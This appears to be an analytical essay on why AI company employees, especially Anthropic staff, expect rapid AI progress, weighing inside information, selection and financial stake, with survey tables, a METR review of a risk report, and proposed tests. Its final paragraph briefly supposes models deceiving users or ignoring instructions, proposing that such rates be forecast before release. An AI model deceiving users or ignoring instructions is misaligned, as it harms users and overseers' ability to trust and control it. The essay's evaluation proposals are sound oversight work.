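Staying in the job is not proof that AI employees think the risk of a catastrophe is small, even if the catastrophe would kill everyone, including them and their families. One person's resignation would hardly change that risk. Suppose an employee's work raises the chance of such a catastrophe by one in a million, and the employee values their own life at $10 million. The expected cost to the employee is $10, while the expected number of deaths across eight billion people is 8,000.

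A completely selfish employee would stay for any reward above $10, even if they thought the company was endangering the world. Another might dislike the job but stay for everyone else's sake, because they believe their work lowers the risk. Outsiders would see the same behavior from both.

Wealth also protects employees from smaller harms. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that most Anthropic employees think AI will be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. Losing a job to AI would be much easier for someone with millions of dollars in AI shares than for most other people who might lose theirs.

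### Why Anthropic's staff expect more from AI

Sacher and colleagues surveyed 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The table combines their main results with figures from Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary.

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
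| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28%, among those with jobs |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

Differences in method account for a little of the gap. Adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those answers out. Counting them as people who don't expect a Nobel-level discovery would reduce the 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap. But the Anthropic respondents were only about a quarter of the company's workforce as of November, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to take part. When the pollster repeated the question in September, the share of adults who expect such a discovery rose to 44%.

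Better information could explain much of the remaining gap between staff and the public. Staff use advanced AI every day and may see models before the public does. Anthropic describes its research institute, which published the survey, as having "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ more in their experience of AI than in their theories about the economy. Their reason is that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment. But staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can already do, which fits this explanation less well. If inside knowledge explains the gap, it must be mostly knowledge of how fast AI is improving.

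Selection could produce the same gap even if employees had no inside knowledge. Someone who considers AI a passing fad is unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and an employee who comes to think so has a good reason to leave.

Money could also produce it. Anthropic's shares are worth far more if AI soon leads to great discoveries than if it stalls, and the survey took place three months before the company went public. Employees could answer honestly and still have spent years paying more attention to encouraging news than to setbacks.

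Shares in one company can't be the whole explanation, because experts elsewhere are also more positive than the public. In an interview with Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" difference between the public and AI insiders. But expertise alone doesn't seem to produce forecasts as bold as company leaders'. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts leaders' predictions with a study of expert opinion. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average member of a long-running expert panel gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23% chance.

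That figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 91% because the rapid scenario includes much more than one great discovery. In it, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes every human software engineer. A commenter also argues that the summary misreports the experts' answers. And the panel answered before the advances of 2026, which were fast enough that boldness alone is not a good reason to dismiss the staff's forecast.

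Companies also use staff opinion in decisions about safety. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers, and one of the 16 never directly answered a key question.

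The convenient answer in that survey was that the model was not very capable, because this supported a finding of low risk. Pay therefore doesn't always lead AI employees to exaggerate AI's power. An employee's financial interest can favour both high expectations for 2030 and low estimates of what today's model can do. These views are consistent, since the risk survey covered the next three months.

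### Believers before they were paid

Many AI employees worried about AI before they owned any shares in AI companies. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety, in 2019, and in 2021 he published a long report on the danger of power-seeking AI. His post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains his later move to help design Claude's character. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

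The obvious reply to such cases is that Anthropic wants to hire people who take AI seriously, so its workforce would be full of early believers whether or not the belief is true. Carlsmith's early belief also differs from the one that pay favours. He believed that AI could be dangerous, whereas pay gives employees a reason to believe that a responsible person should therefore help a leading company build it. Soares was worried about AI long before 2026 too, and he campaigns for companies to stop building it. Their early concern can't explain why they disagree about working for an AI company, and each now works for an organisation whose position on this matches his own.

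The companies' critics have interests too. Soares leads MIRI, an organisation whose purpose depends on the danger being real, and he co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would be inconsistent to discount everything an Anthropic employee says because of money but accept everything Soares says. However, Soares has much less money at stake, and he left Google for MIRI, which an able engineer who wanted to be rich would be unlikely to do.

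Defenders can also point out that AI companies warn about their own products, which fund salespeople rarely do. In an early statement of its views, Anthropic wrote that "we aren't confident it will go well". It also admitted that nearly everyone who had claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, "often laughably so".

Critics answer that warnings can be good for business. A company that warns that its product might transform or endanger the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful, and its candour may attract idealistic recruits. Companies that call for regulation can also try to shape it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

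A warning is better evidence when it hurts the company that gives it. By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, credits it with bold stands "at substantial cost" but also with deeply disappointing decisions. Anthropic has donated $40 million this year to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which is a large sum but about 0.05% of what the company raised in November.

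### Records that would separate the explanations

Information, selection and money could each explain why employees are confident about AI, so more examples of confident employees won't show which matters most, but other comparisons would.

| If the main cause is | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Better information | Outside testers with the same access but no shares make similar forecasts |
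| Selection | Applicants already make similar forecasts, including those who turn the job down |
| Financial stake | Forecasts rise after employees receive shares, and similar colleagues with larger holdings are more confident |

Anthropic could do much of this itself. It already surveys its staff, and it knows when each person joined and how many shares they have. It could ask recruits for forecasts before making them an offer, then ask the same questions every year, including of people who leave. It could also check whether employees rate the same model as less capable when their answers will affect its release.

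Employees' choices will be more informative once they can sell their shares freely. Pollard reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. An employee who then sold nearly all of them, irrevocably gave away much of the money and kept making the same forecasts would be hard to accuse of talking up an investment, though they would still have a salary and a reputation to protect.

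Dated forecasts would test accuracy, which personal conduct can't. AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* summarises predictions that Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, made in May 2026. He expects AI and people working together to make a Nobel prize-winning discovery by May 2027, companies run entirely by AI to be earning millions of dollars by November 2027, and AI systems to be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028. The forecast about companies will be the easiest to score. The Nobel forecast may take decades, because committees often wait that long before recognising a discovery.

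Even a perfect score on these predictions would show only that Clark understands how fast AI is advancing. To show good judgment about safety, employees would have to predict what goes wrong. Before each release, they could record how often they expect the model to deceive its users or ignore its instructions, and outside testers could publish those estimates beside their test results.
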